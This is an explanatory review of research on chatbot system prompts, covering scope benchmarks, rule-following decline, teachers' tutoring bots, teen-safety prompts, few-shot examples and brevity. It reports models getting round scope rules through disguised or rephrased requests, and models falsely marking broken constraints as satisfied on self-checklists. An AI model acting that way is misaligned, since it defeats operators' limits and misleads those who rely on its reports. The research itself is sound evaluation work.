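At $\alpha=0$ the model behaves normally, and higher values favour tokens that the operator's prompt made more likely. On a smaller sample of the OffTopicEval questions, $\alpha=1$ raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 17.6 to 49.9. Acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73%, and to 44% at $\alpha=2$, according to Dong and colleagues' own table, although they write that it held steady. For Qwen-2.5 7B the loss outweighed the gain, so the overall score fell. The method also needs access to raw scores, so they could test it only on open models.

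Their starting figure for Llama-3.1 8B was 17.6, compared with 23.8 in the original study. The exact number changed with the sample and settings, but the model did badly both times, so the new figure is a partial check on the original.

### Exam questions and real customers

Users are unlikely to ask a bank's chatbot a multiple-choice question about virology. Real off-topic requests are more like those in the news, such as requests to write code, plan a party or explain magic mushrooms. A model might refuse an exam question more readily because it is so obviously out of place, or answer it more readily because training data contains so many exam questions. The study can't show which, so its percentages are not estimates of how often a real chatbot would go off topic.

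The multiple-choice format also causes trouble for the in-scope questions. LinguaBuddy, the language-practice bot, has a rule against giving students exam answers, so refusing a multiple-choice question might be good judgement, but the benchmark counts it as an error. On the other hand, all three checkers had to agree that a question was in scope, which removed the borderline cases where a bot is most likely to wrongly refuse real customers.

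A few "off-topic" questions may have been on topic for some bots. The researchers used a small model to screen each exam question against one randomly chosen bot, then gave the questions that passed to all 21. A geography question that passed the check against BankHelper would also have gone to TripPlanner, which may give general information about destinations. This probably had little effect on the results, because most of the exam subjects are unrelated to the bots' work.

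Lei and colleagues argue that a bot which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and that this signals a risk of costly errors like Air Canada's. The comparison doesn't fit, because Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer to a question within its scope. A bot could score 100 on this benchmark and still make up a refund policy.

The study also did not test whether models that answer algebra questions break more serious rules. McCauley and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they do, since a model can follow one kind of rule well and another poorly. A weaker version of the argument holds up better. An algebra question put to BankHelper is about as easy a case as a scope rule will meet, so an operator has little reason to trust a model that fails it with subtler cases.

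Other tests support the general pattern more than the exact figures. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues wrote 5,920 questions for organisations in eight industries, each with its own rules for what the bot may and may not do. Seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of prohibited requests designed to get past the rules. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models refuse unsafe requests, found that a model can look well balanced on one benchmark and refuse far too much on another.

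### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval results for the leading models of 2026. They would probably do well on the plain questions. The best models of 2025 did, and McCauley and colleagues found the same in July 2026 when a system prompt limited a model to certain topics. But a high score would not guarantee that a model stays on topic. In the original study, researchers got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a forbidden coding question by disguising it further, with a method they did not publish.

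The closest test of newer models concerns a harder problem than staying on topic. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 30 companies, put each one's rules in a system prompt, and asked questions to which two or more rules applied at once. For example, one bot may describe products but must not give personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, the bot should give the nutrition facts without the advice, so it is wrong either to refuse outright or to answer everything.

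Five models got only 2–4% of questions wrong when a single rule applied. When the same rules applied together, error rates for the nine models in the full test ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second best at 18.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 27.0%. Questions that involved several rules but did not make them interact had an error rate of only 1.3%, so the number of rules was not the problem. Most models did worst when the bot had to check something, such as a customer's identity, before answering. Models often gave the right answer too early.

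Like OffTopicEval's rates, these are not typical of daily use, because Liu and colleagues had a model write questions that would tempt a bot to follow one rule and miss another. The error rate on two test models was 4% when they gave the question-writing model only the companies' rules, and 32% when they used their full method. A language model graded the answers and missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample, so the true rates on these questions are probably higher.

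They also had people check 1,000 real exchanges from the chatbots of an unnamed company. The bots got 17.4% wrong overall. The error rate was 2.2% where no rule clearly applied, 9.4% where one did and 29.0% where several did. Nearly half of the exchanges were of the last kind, although the customers were presumably not trying to test the bots.

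## Teachers' chatbots in real conversations

In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with chatbots that college teachers had built. The teachers were taking a nine-week online course about AI in education, which required them to build at least one bot on Playlab, a nonprofit platform where people write a bot's instructions in plain language. Between February 2025 and July 2026, 85 of them built 217 bots.

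The teachers released 35 of these to their intended users, mostly students, who had 900 conversations with them. The instructions for the released bots had a median length of 500 words, and 32 of the 35 bots had files attached, such as a syllabus or a textbook. When the researchers exported the data, 30 ran on Claude models and five on GPT models. (Some of the earlier conversations probably took place on older versions.)

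### What went wrong

Liu and colleagues checked each conversation against the teacher's instructions for 29 kinds of failure, including false statements, ignored questions and solutions given away too early. They counted each kind at most once per conversation.

Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 45 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences, revised the label definitions, and gave the new definitions to GPT-5.6 Sol with ten other labelled conversations as examples. The model served as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Its kappa against the settled labels was 0.85, and it labelled the remaining conversations alone.

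That is good agreement, but the same 45 conversations had helped shape the definitions, and the figure pools all 29 kinds of failure. A failure that occurs in 10% of conversations would appear in only four or five of the 45, so the judge's accuracy on any single kind is uncertain.

Six kinds of failure occurred in more than 10% of conversations:

| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8% |
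| Did not introduce its role and scope | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once | 21.1% |
| Did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |

In 37.1% of conversations, the bot gave too much information, asked too many questions, or both. Drifting off the subject, a separate category, stayed below 10%. The bots mostly stayed on topic but often didn't handle it the way the teacher had laid out. The codebook's example of a forbidden act is a bot that must never write a student's essay but produces a full draft after the student rephrases the request twice.

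Only some of these failures violated the teacher's instructions. The judge counted a missing introduction or an overlong answer even if the teacher had given no instruction about it. The figure for skipped steps may also include closing steps that the bot didn't reach because the conversation ended early. The median user sent three messages, and 28% of conversations ended after one exchange.

Five popular bots also dominate the totals, with 56.4% of the conversations. One physics tutor gave away answers too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations. Those roughly 61 cases are most of the 77 in the collection, so the overall rate of 8.6% mostly reflects this one tutor.

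### The repair

Liu and colleagues then designed a repair for the six common failures. It leaves the teacher's prompt unchanged and adds more text around it.

Before any student uses the bot, its model reads the teacher's prompt and lists what the student has to do. For a bot that coaches students on setting goals, the list might include naming a goal and choosing a deadline. The model must support each item with an exact quotation from the prompt, and a program checks that the quotation appears there. This check catches requirements the model has invented, but not those it has misunderstood. The software stores the list.

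Next, the model writes the first message the student sees, a welcome of one or two sentences about its role and scope, followed by any opening question the teacher required.

Each time the student sends a message, the software gives the model the teacher's prompt, six added instructions, the stored list and the whole conversation. Each added instruction addresses one failure. For example, one allows only a single new question or small task per reply, another suggests 180–300 words for replies to broad requests, and another forbids the bot from doing work the teacher reserved for the student. The model uses the list and the conversation to work out which steps the student has completed, then asks for a missing one. It writes one reply, which goes out without a second check, and nothing in the software stops the model from skipping a step.

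This is slightly more than prompt engineering, since a program assembles the text and runs the model twice before the conversation starts. But the program affects the replies only through words in the context window.

To test the repair, the researchers recruited 200 American college students through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and used the ten bots with the most real conversations. They randomly gave half the students the original bot and half the repaired one. Each student read a short scenario, played the intended user, and chatted for at least three minutes. The same LLM judge labelled the results:

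| Failure | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Too much information | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Forbidden act | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| No introduction | 6.9% | 0.9% |

The average number of these failures per conversation fell 65%, from 1.406 to 0.489. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.73 to 1.10 failures per conversation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This randomised trial with human users is evidence that prompt engineering reduces these failures.

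Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from shorter replies and fewer questions, which are easy to ask of a model. Skipped steps remained the most common failure, even though the stored list was meant to prevent them. Forbidden acts fell by more than half, but with 100 students in each group, the true reduction could be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points.

### What the trial leaves open

The researchers wrote the repair to prevent six failures and then counted those same six, using the same definitions and the same judge. An instruction to ask one question at a time will almost automatically reduce the number of replies with several questions, but a lower count does not show that students were better off.

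The 23 kinds of failure that the repair did not target provide a partial check. The average for all 29 kinds fell from 2.968 to 0.991. Subtracting the six targeted kinds leaves a fall from 1.562 to 0.502, or 68%, so the untargeted failures declined at least as much as the targeted ones. However, some of the untargeted failures are closely related to the targeted ones. For example, bots that asked fewer questions also got stuck repeating the same question less often (17.8% before, 2.8% after).

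One failure, giving away answers too early, rose from 6.0% to 9.8% of conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the instructions against excessive questioning pushed the bots towards answering sooner. A teacher who mainly wants students to think for themselves might prefer the original bot.

The fall in incorrect content also needs some care to interpret, because neither the original nor the repaired bots could open the teachers' attached files in the published version of the software. Both had instructions to admit this. Four of the ten bots are meant to answer questions about a syllabus, so their error rates are little evidence of how often a bot would misstate a deadline if it could read the syllabus.

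The trial did not measure learning, and the participants were acting out a scenario for $3, not trying to pass a course. The researchers also didn't test the parts of the repair separately, so a teacher who wants to copy only one part can't tell whether to choose the welcome, the stored list or one of the six instructions.

### Each added rule is another chance to fail

A 500-word prompt can easily contain ten requirements. Suppose a bot keeps each of them 97% of the time, and that breaking one makes it no more or less likely to break another. The chance that it keeps all ten is

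$$0.97^{10}\approx 0.74$$

So the bot breaks at least one rule in about one reply in four, although it seems to follow each rule reliably. To follow all ten rules in 97% of replies, it would have to follow each one about 99.7% of the time.

In practice, whether a model breaks one rule is nearly independent of whether it breaks another. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 rules that a program could check, such as avoiding a certain letter. The average correlation between failures on two rules was 0.07. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of the individual rules but followed all eight in 5.7% of replies.

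Multiplying the average rate by itself eight times would have predicted less than 0.1%. The real figure was higher because models and rules differ, and a strong model with eight easy rules may well keep them all. The multiplication gives a rough estimate that tends to be too low when the rates behind the average vary widely.

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which users added requirements along the way. In the part that programs could check, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The average fell from 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 12.5% on tasks with three. The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts, so every task was solvable.

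Many of those constraints were awkward even on their own, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. The other part of the benchmark is closer to a teacher's prompt, with instructions like keeping a persona or staying within a scope. In that part, the models satisfied 90.6% of individual requirements, and each task had 6.8 requirements on average. If the models met each requirement independently at that rate, they would satisfy all of them on about 51% of tasks. The 14 models did so on between 53.0% and 76.5% of tasks.

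Changing the format of a long list of rules doesn't seem to make a chatbot follow all of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test of five models with 10 to 160 rules in four formats. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed them all, whatever the format. Letting a model reason before answering helped more in Xu and colleagues' tests, where it raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

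### Longer conversations

Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between four and ten user messages, and models followed early constraints as often as recent ones. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) did find a decline in *SEQUOR*, which simulated conversations with 50 user messages and took its rules from real users' requests, such as a ban on pronouns. When the first message set a single rule for the whole conversation, accuracy in following it fell by 26% from the first reply to the last, averaged over 11 models.

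The fall was 38% with three rules from the start and 63% when the user began with one rule and added two more, though part of the 63% reflects the change from one rule to three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single rule, 25% with three and 40% when rules accumulated.

The rule may have been missing from some of the weaker models' input, because the software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew the context window. But this can't be the whole explanation, because average accuracy also fell by 27% in another version of the test, where the rules kept changing and none in force was more than 15 messages old.

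Part of the cause probably lies in attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The weights add up to one. If the model spread them evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ tokens of conversation would get a share of

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token prompt would get half of it after 500 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 4,500. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured a similar decline in small open models. He put two different prompts before the same text and recorded how much the model's internal state differed as the text continued. When the text was ten times as long, about 20–28% of the difference remained. The experiment didn't test whether the models followed their prompts, and nobody has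 shown that prompts lose influence at the same rate in the largest models.

A model's own earlier lapses may add to the problem by acting as examples, as off-topic answers probably did in OffTopicEval. In Canaverde and colleagues' test, accuracy returned to its original level when the user replaced an old rule with a new one, then began to fall again. Accuracy may have recovered because the new rule was recent or because the model had not yet broken it. The decline may also stop eventually. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models moved away from their goals for a while and then levelled off.

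The median student sent only three messages, so conversation length is unlikely to explain most of the steps that the teachers' bots skipped. The number of requirements is a more plausible cause.

### Reciting a rule and breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether a model that breaks a rule has lost track of it. Kruthof gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, and asked for a proposal. Over the next few messages, the user pressed for something more novel or for one more component. After each of the first five replies, the software copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the constraints in the copy, so that the restatement could not influence the real conversation.

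The models' final restatements of the constraints were 97.3% accurate on average, but their proposals followed the constraints much less reliably. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of pressured conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but violated at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

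The gap between the judges is large because most cases were borderline. Opus classed about 90% of them as stretching a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. But human raters, who did not know which model or condition they were rating, found outright violations in 36.6% of pressured conversations and 7.7% of single replies.

A model that can recite a rule has shown only that the rule is still available to it. Reciting is a single task with the answer in the context window, but to write a proposal the model has to follow the rule, cover the subject and meet the user's latest request all at once, and the latest request may take priority. Kruthof leaves the exact cause open. Still, the finding means an operator can't test a bot by asking it what its rules are. Asking it to check its own work was no better. When a proposal's closing checklist included a constraint the proposal had broken,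 the model marked it as satisfied in 223 of 229 cases.

Reminders help to a degree. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an earlier test with conversations of up to 20 turns, where repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points. In Kruthof's test, making the model revisit the brief twice lowered Qwen3 235B's failure rate from 55.4% to 36.0% but barely changed Llama's.

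*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD, and the researchers measured how far each strayed from the role. Repeating the full prompt reduced this drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The best method reduced it by 87%, using a second model to monitor the conversation and write a specific correction when needed. But that model relied on scores from the same questionnaire the researchers used to measure drift, so its advantage is open to the same doubt as the repair of the teachers' bots.

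### One safety prompt for 18 chatbots

Operators often need one prompt to change many kinds of behaviour at once. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt in conversations about teenagers' mental health. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another model graded the conversations. Half the conversations had no system prompt, and the other half had one stating that the user was 13–17 years old and instructing the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence.

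The prompt lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every chatbot improved. With the prompt, rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The scoring was strict, because the researchers ran several versions of each scenario and counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version. The baseline had no prompt, so the comparison does not show how much an operator could gain by improving an existing prompt.

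The prompt worked best on behaviour it named. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although most of the remaining responses only partly met the criterion. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A chatbot can fairly mechanically follow an instruction to avoid romantic roleplay, but it has to recognise a veiled hint before it can act on it.

Some limits also weakened when the teenager pushed back after a refusal. Failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 with it. The prompt made more difference for help with substance misuse, where it cut the increase from 11.9 points to 4.0.

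Nine of the chatbots produced reasoning text that Mock and colleagues could examine. When the reasoning did not identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not include every action the criterion required, 58% failed. When it included every required action, 14% failed. Some of that difference may be because obvious risks are easier to handle, but identifying a risk did not ensure a safe reply.

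## Example answers and style rules: a test on British public services

Most of the failures counted in teachers' chatbots were broken rules. Operators also want answers to be true, and two simple ways to encourage this are showing the model good answers and telling it how to write. In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, published a test relevant to both methods, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). It contains 22,066 questions about benefits, tax, driving, immigration and other public services, assembled from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website.

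A Qwen model wrote the questions in the style of posts on Reddit and similar forums. It gave each one an imaginary asker with an age, income and region, and wrote a reference answer of about 500 characters using only the gov.uk text. The researchers then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four ChatGPT models. The models had to answer from memory. (GOV.UK Chat, the government's own chatbot, draws only on published guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026).)

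Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice, but some odd reference answers remain. The researchers print one written for an imaginary employer who is under 18. It gives three weeks as the usual wait for a refund, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details.

### Scoring the answers

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply into separate claims and judged whether the reference answer supported each one. If the reference contains $k$ facts, and the reply makes $n$ claims of which $s$ have support, the score is

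$$F=\frac{2pr}{p+r},\qquad p=\frac{s}{n},\qquad r=\min\left(\frac{s}{k},1\right)$$

Here $p$ falls when the reply makes unsupported claims and $r$ falls when it leaves things out. Suppose the reference has ten facts. A long reply with 16 claims, 12 of them supported, gets $p=0.75$, $r=1$ and a score of 0.86. A short reply with eight claims, seven supported, gets $p=0.875$, $r=0.7$ and a score of 0.78. The long reply scores higher even though it contains four unsupported claims and the short one contains only one. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean more falsehoods. An unsupported claim may also be true but missing from a 500-character reference.

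The judge also seems lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 16.6 more claims per reply than the reference and still scored 0.87, which under this formula requires at least 77% of its claims to have support. If the reference had ten facts, those ten would have to support more than 20 claims. Majithia and colleagues write that they disregard claims beyond the number in the reference, but the formula doesn't do this. They compared 100 outputs from the scoring software with human judgments and describe the agreement as strong, but give no figure for it. The scores are best read as a rough measure of agreement with a short official answer.

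Without examples, average scores ranged from 0.745 for Kimi K2 to 0.873 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Every model's median was higher than its average because most answers were good and a minority of bad ones pulled the average down. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.956, an average of 0.810 and a standard deviation of 0.33, which is roughly what would result if six answers in seven scored about 0.95 and the seventh scored zero. Haiku had a lower median, 0.923, but its standard deviation was only 0.18, so it must have had far fewer terrible answers. An operator who compared the two models by their typical answers would choose ChatGPT 5.2, despite its greater risk of a terrible one.

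All five OpenAI models had standard deviations above 0.3, and none of the other six did. The cause could be the models or how the scoring software handled their replies.

Some of the errors could have cost people money. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly told a user that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

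### What three examples changed

In the other half of the test, the prompt included three sample questions with answers, about council tax arrears, Tax-Free Childcare and learning to drive. The table shows each model's score without them, and how the score and the number of claims per reply changed with them:

| Model | Score without examples | Change in score | Change in claims |
|---|---|---|---|
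| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | +0.054 | +1.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | +0.031 | +0.69 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | +0.013 | +0.16 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | +0.010 | +0.05 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | +0.010 | −1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | −0.006 | −0.96 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | −0.010 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | −0.012 | −0.63 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | −0.030 | +1.10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | −0.043 | −1.54 |
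| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | −0.045 | −3.41 |

Six scores fell and five rose, and the average across models barely changed, from 0.813 to 0.810. The four ChatGPT results are based on only 500 questions each and could be off by about 0.04 in either direction, so their changes could be due to chance. The larger changes among the other models are too big to be chance, and they include both increases and decreases.

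The Open Data Institute wrote in its press release that models given examples "spoke less and became less accurate", but this is true of only five of the eleven models. It wrote more carefully on its report page that a model made to say less "sometimes gets more things wrong".

In nine of the eleven models, the score and the number of claims moved in the same direction. The exceptions were ChatGPT 5.2 and o3. Majithia and colleagues' discussion attributes o3's result, more claims and a lower score, to 5.2. A coin tossed eleven times would land the same way at least nine times about 6.5% of the time, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. The formula may also produce some of the pattern by itself, because a reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to cover the reference. That can't explain all of it, since even the shortened replies made more claims than the reference on average.

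The institute explains this by saying that models asked to concentrate their answers don't put gov.uk ahead of other sources. That is hard to reconcile with the test, because the models had no sources to choose between and could draw only on their training.

The sample answers may have contributed to the problem. The council tax question doesn't mention water bills, but the answer discusses water arrears at length, so it is an example of adding unrequested material. The childcare answer gives the government top-up as 20% of a parent's payments, but the government adds £2 for every £8 the parent pays in, which is 25%. None of the three answers includes an admission of a gap in knowledge.

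An earlier version of the project suggested the opposite. *OpenGovCorpus*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, reported "strong few-shot gains" on about 7,500 questions. That version was scored differently, partly on how closely a reply's wording resembled the reference answer. Examples written in the same style as the reference answers would probably raise such a score even if the facts in the replies stayed the same.

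### What a model takes from an example

An example answer can show the model how long a reply should be, what tone to use, what a typical answer contains, and which questions to answer. The operator rarely says which of these the model should copy.

Early experiments found that models copied the form of examples more than their content. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models on tasks such as labelling a sentence as positive or negative, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The examples helped by showing the possible labels, what the inputs looked like and the format that paired them. The models could already recognise a negative sentence, and the examples mostly indicated which task to do.

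Wrong answers in a shop's examples can still do harm. A model can recognise a complaint without help, but it has no independent source for one shop's returns policy. If an example gives the returns period as 60 days and nothing else in the context window contradicts it, the model is likely to repeat it.

The order and balance of examples also mattered. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often in its examples and the label that came last. Rearranging the same examples could move accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. They measured this bias by giving the model an empty question, such as "N/A", then corrected for it. In its simplest form, the correction divides each label's probability by the probability it got for the empty question and rescales:

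$$P'(y)\propto\frac{P(y\mid\text{question})}{P(y\mid\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose the examples lean positive, so the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 when the input is just "N/A". For a real review, it gives "positive" 0.7. Dividing each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for positive and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for negative. The corrected answer is therefore negative, at 63% once the two scores are rescaled to sum to 1. This correction works for a short list of labels but not for a chatbot's free-form replies.

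*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the effect of example order across models of several sizes. An order that worked well for one model often did badly for another, so no order was good for models in general.

Newer models seem to need examples less, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that replacing the standard eight worked solutions with better ones improved results, but models given no examples did about as well. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that telling a model to reason step by step now brings only a modest gain, and attributes most of the benefit of carefully selected examples to their quality. That study used one set of school maths problems and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

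These results apply only partly to customer service. A maths model already has the knowledge the examples would demonstrate, but a shop's examples may be the only place its delivery times appear. The maths tests also don't measure whether current models still tend to repeat the most common or most recent kind of reply in the examples.

### Six answers, or four answers and two refusals

Suppose the bicycle shop gives its bot only six sample questions with answers, and no documents. They cover returns (30 days), delivery (three working days), opening hours, the price of a puncture repair, the warranty on frames (two years) and whether the shop fits child seats. All six answers are helpful.

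The shop then tries another set that keeps the first four samples and replaces the last two with refusals. In one, a customer wants help with a history essay, and the bot says it can only discuss the shop. In the other, a customer asks whether a lock comes with theft insurance, and the bot says it doesn't have that information and gives the shop's phone number.

| Customer's question | With six answers | With four answers and two refusals |
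|---|---|---|
| Can I return a helmet after three weeks? | Fact supplied | Fact supplied |
| How long is the warranty on a frame? | Fact supplied | Fact missing, but a model for admitting it |
| Can I return a helmet I crashed in? | Fact missing, and only confident answers to imitate | Fact missing, but a model for admitting it |
| Can you write me some Python? | No boundary | A refusal of a similar request |
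| Can you plan a ride for Sunday? | No boundary | Still unclear |

We can only reason about what the bot would do with each set, since none of these studies compared such prompts. With six answers, the crashed helmet is the most dangerous question, because the 30-day rule seems to apply, every sample is a confident reply, and the easiest continuation is "Yes, within 30 days." The other set makes the bot more likely to admit it doesn't know, but it leaves out two facts, so a customer who asks about child seats may get a phone number instead of an answer.

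The bot could also start refusing questions it should answer. Refusals make up a third of the samples, while off-topic questions were only 5% of this shop's conversations in the earlier example. If models still favor the last example they see, putting both refusals at the end would make excessive refusals more likely, so it seems safer to mix them in. Adding a helpful reply to a question that only sounds off topic, such as the one from the customer with the broken wrist, would also show the bot what it should still answer.

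Refusals fell after Lei and colleagues added samples to OffTopicEval's prompts, which fits this reasoning, but they never varied the mix of helpful replies and refusals.

### Choosing examples for each question

A shop with 300 good past answers does not have to use the same six in every prompt. Software can compare each new question with the stored ones and add the closest few, with their answers, to the prompt. Majithia and colleagues' scoring software uses the same method when it splits a reply into claims. It finds similar texts that someone has already split correctly by using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

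Those examples teach a method for dividing a sentence about tax, and the facts in them don't affect the result. If the shop's software instead finds a stored answer about crashed helmets and the bot repeats its content, the example has become a source. The shop is then doing retrieval from its past answers, with the usual problems. The closest match may be about shoes instead of helmets, or date from before the policy changed. A sample answer doesn't usually indicate whether the model should imitate it or treat it as fact.

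Choosing examples to match each question can help a great deal or make results worse. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) tests ten small models, including in a condition named after BM25, a standard keyword-search method, that apparently adds matching examples to the prompt. In that condition, the share of a reply's wording that follows the reference rose for four models and fell for six. It rose from 16.1 to 50.3 for Mistral 7B and fell from 21.3 to 5.0 for Gemma-2 9B. This measures similarity of wording rather than accuracy, but differences this large suggest that an operator should try the method on its own model before relying on it.

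### Asking for short answers

Many operators tell their bots to be brief, because short replies cost less and customers like them. According to the Open Data Institute, accuracy dropped when the researchers "experimented with forcing models to be more concise". The published study contains no separate experiment on conciseness. Its printed prompt, which includes the examples, already asks for a concise answer, and the drop occurred in models that made fewer claims after seeing examples. So the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from brevity and how much from the three examples.

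Giskard, a French company that sells software for testing AI systems, did test brevity directly. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, based on satirical websites such as The Onion. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, and a model passed if it did not present the joke as fact.

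About half the questions came with a neutral prompt or none, and the others with a request to answer briefly, concisely or "in a few words". Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and all three Claude models, did significantly worse when asked for short answers, by up to 20%. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, suggests that a good rebuttal needs room to explain what is wrong with the question. That is plausible, but "no country has announced this" is only five words. The form of the question may matter as much. If someone asks "which country" and the operator wants a few words, the name of a country fits perfectly, and the false premise goes through unchallenged. A customer who asks the bicycle shop how long its free crash repairs last, when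 it offers none, might get "12 months" for the same reason. (This too is a prediction.)

Giskard has a commercial interest in showing that models fail, and its partners on the project include Google DeepMind, whose models were among those tested. But the company published its prompts, its code and a public set of questions, so others can check the result. Three of the 17 models tested also graded the answers, by majority vote. The larger limitation is that the published comparison of brief and neutral prompts covers only the satirical questions, and most customers don't ask about invented news. Le Jeune and colleagues also had 679 ordinary factual questions, based on Wikipedia and newspapers, but didn't publish that comparison for them.

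The models in that test are now old. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, December 2025) reported that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro resisted false premises little or no better than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. It gave no new figures for brief prompts, so it is uncertain whether brevity is still as harmful.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points when he limited replies to 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension. But he tested this on only 115 of 1,485 questions, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Results on questions selected this way tend to improve under almost any change, so the gain is weak evidence about typical questions. On the reading comprehension set, which most resembles answering from a shop's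 documents, large models fell slightly further behind small ones under the limit.

When a bot answers from documents, a shorter answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong, but it may also leave out an exception the customer needs to know about. For the returns desk, the answer "30 days" is correct but incomplete if worn helmets can't be returned.

Style instructions reliably change style. The Department for Education's *How we made AI responses easier to use and trust* describes how staff rewrote prompts to match the government's plain-English guidelines, which improved the readability score of all four summaries they tried. But readability scores don't measure accuracy, and a false sentence is probably easier to believe when it is written in plain English.

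Length also affects whether readers catch mistakes. In an experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of noticing a wrong answer if it was of medium length, 31% if it was long and 25% if it was short. A very short answer gives the reader little to check, and a long one can make the error harder to find. An operator who cuts replies to a single line may therefore receive fewer complaints about false answers even if the chatbot is no more accurate.

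## Telling a model to say it does not know

Since customers fail to notice many wrong answers, an operator would usually rather have a chatbot that says when it doesn't know. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence is called abstention, and the obvious way to get it is to ask for it in the prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

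### Why models guess

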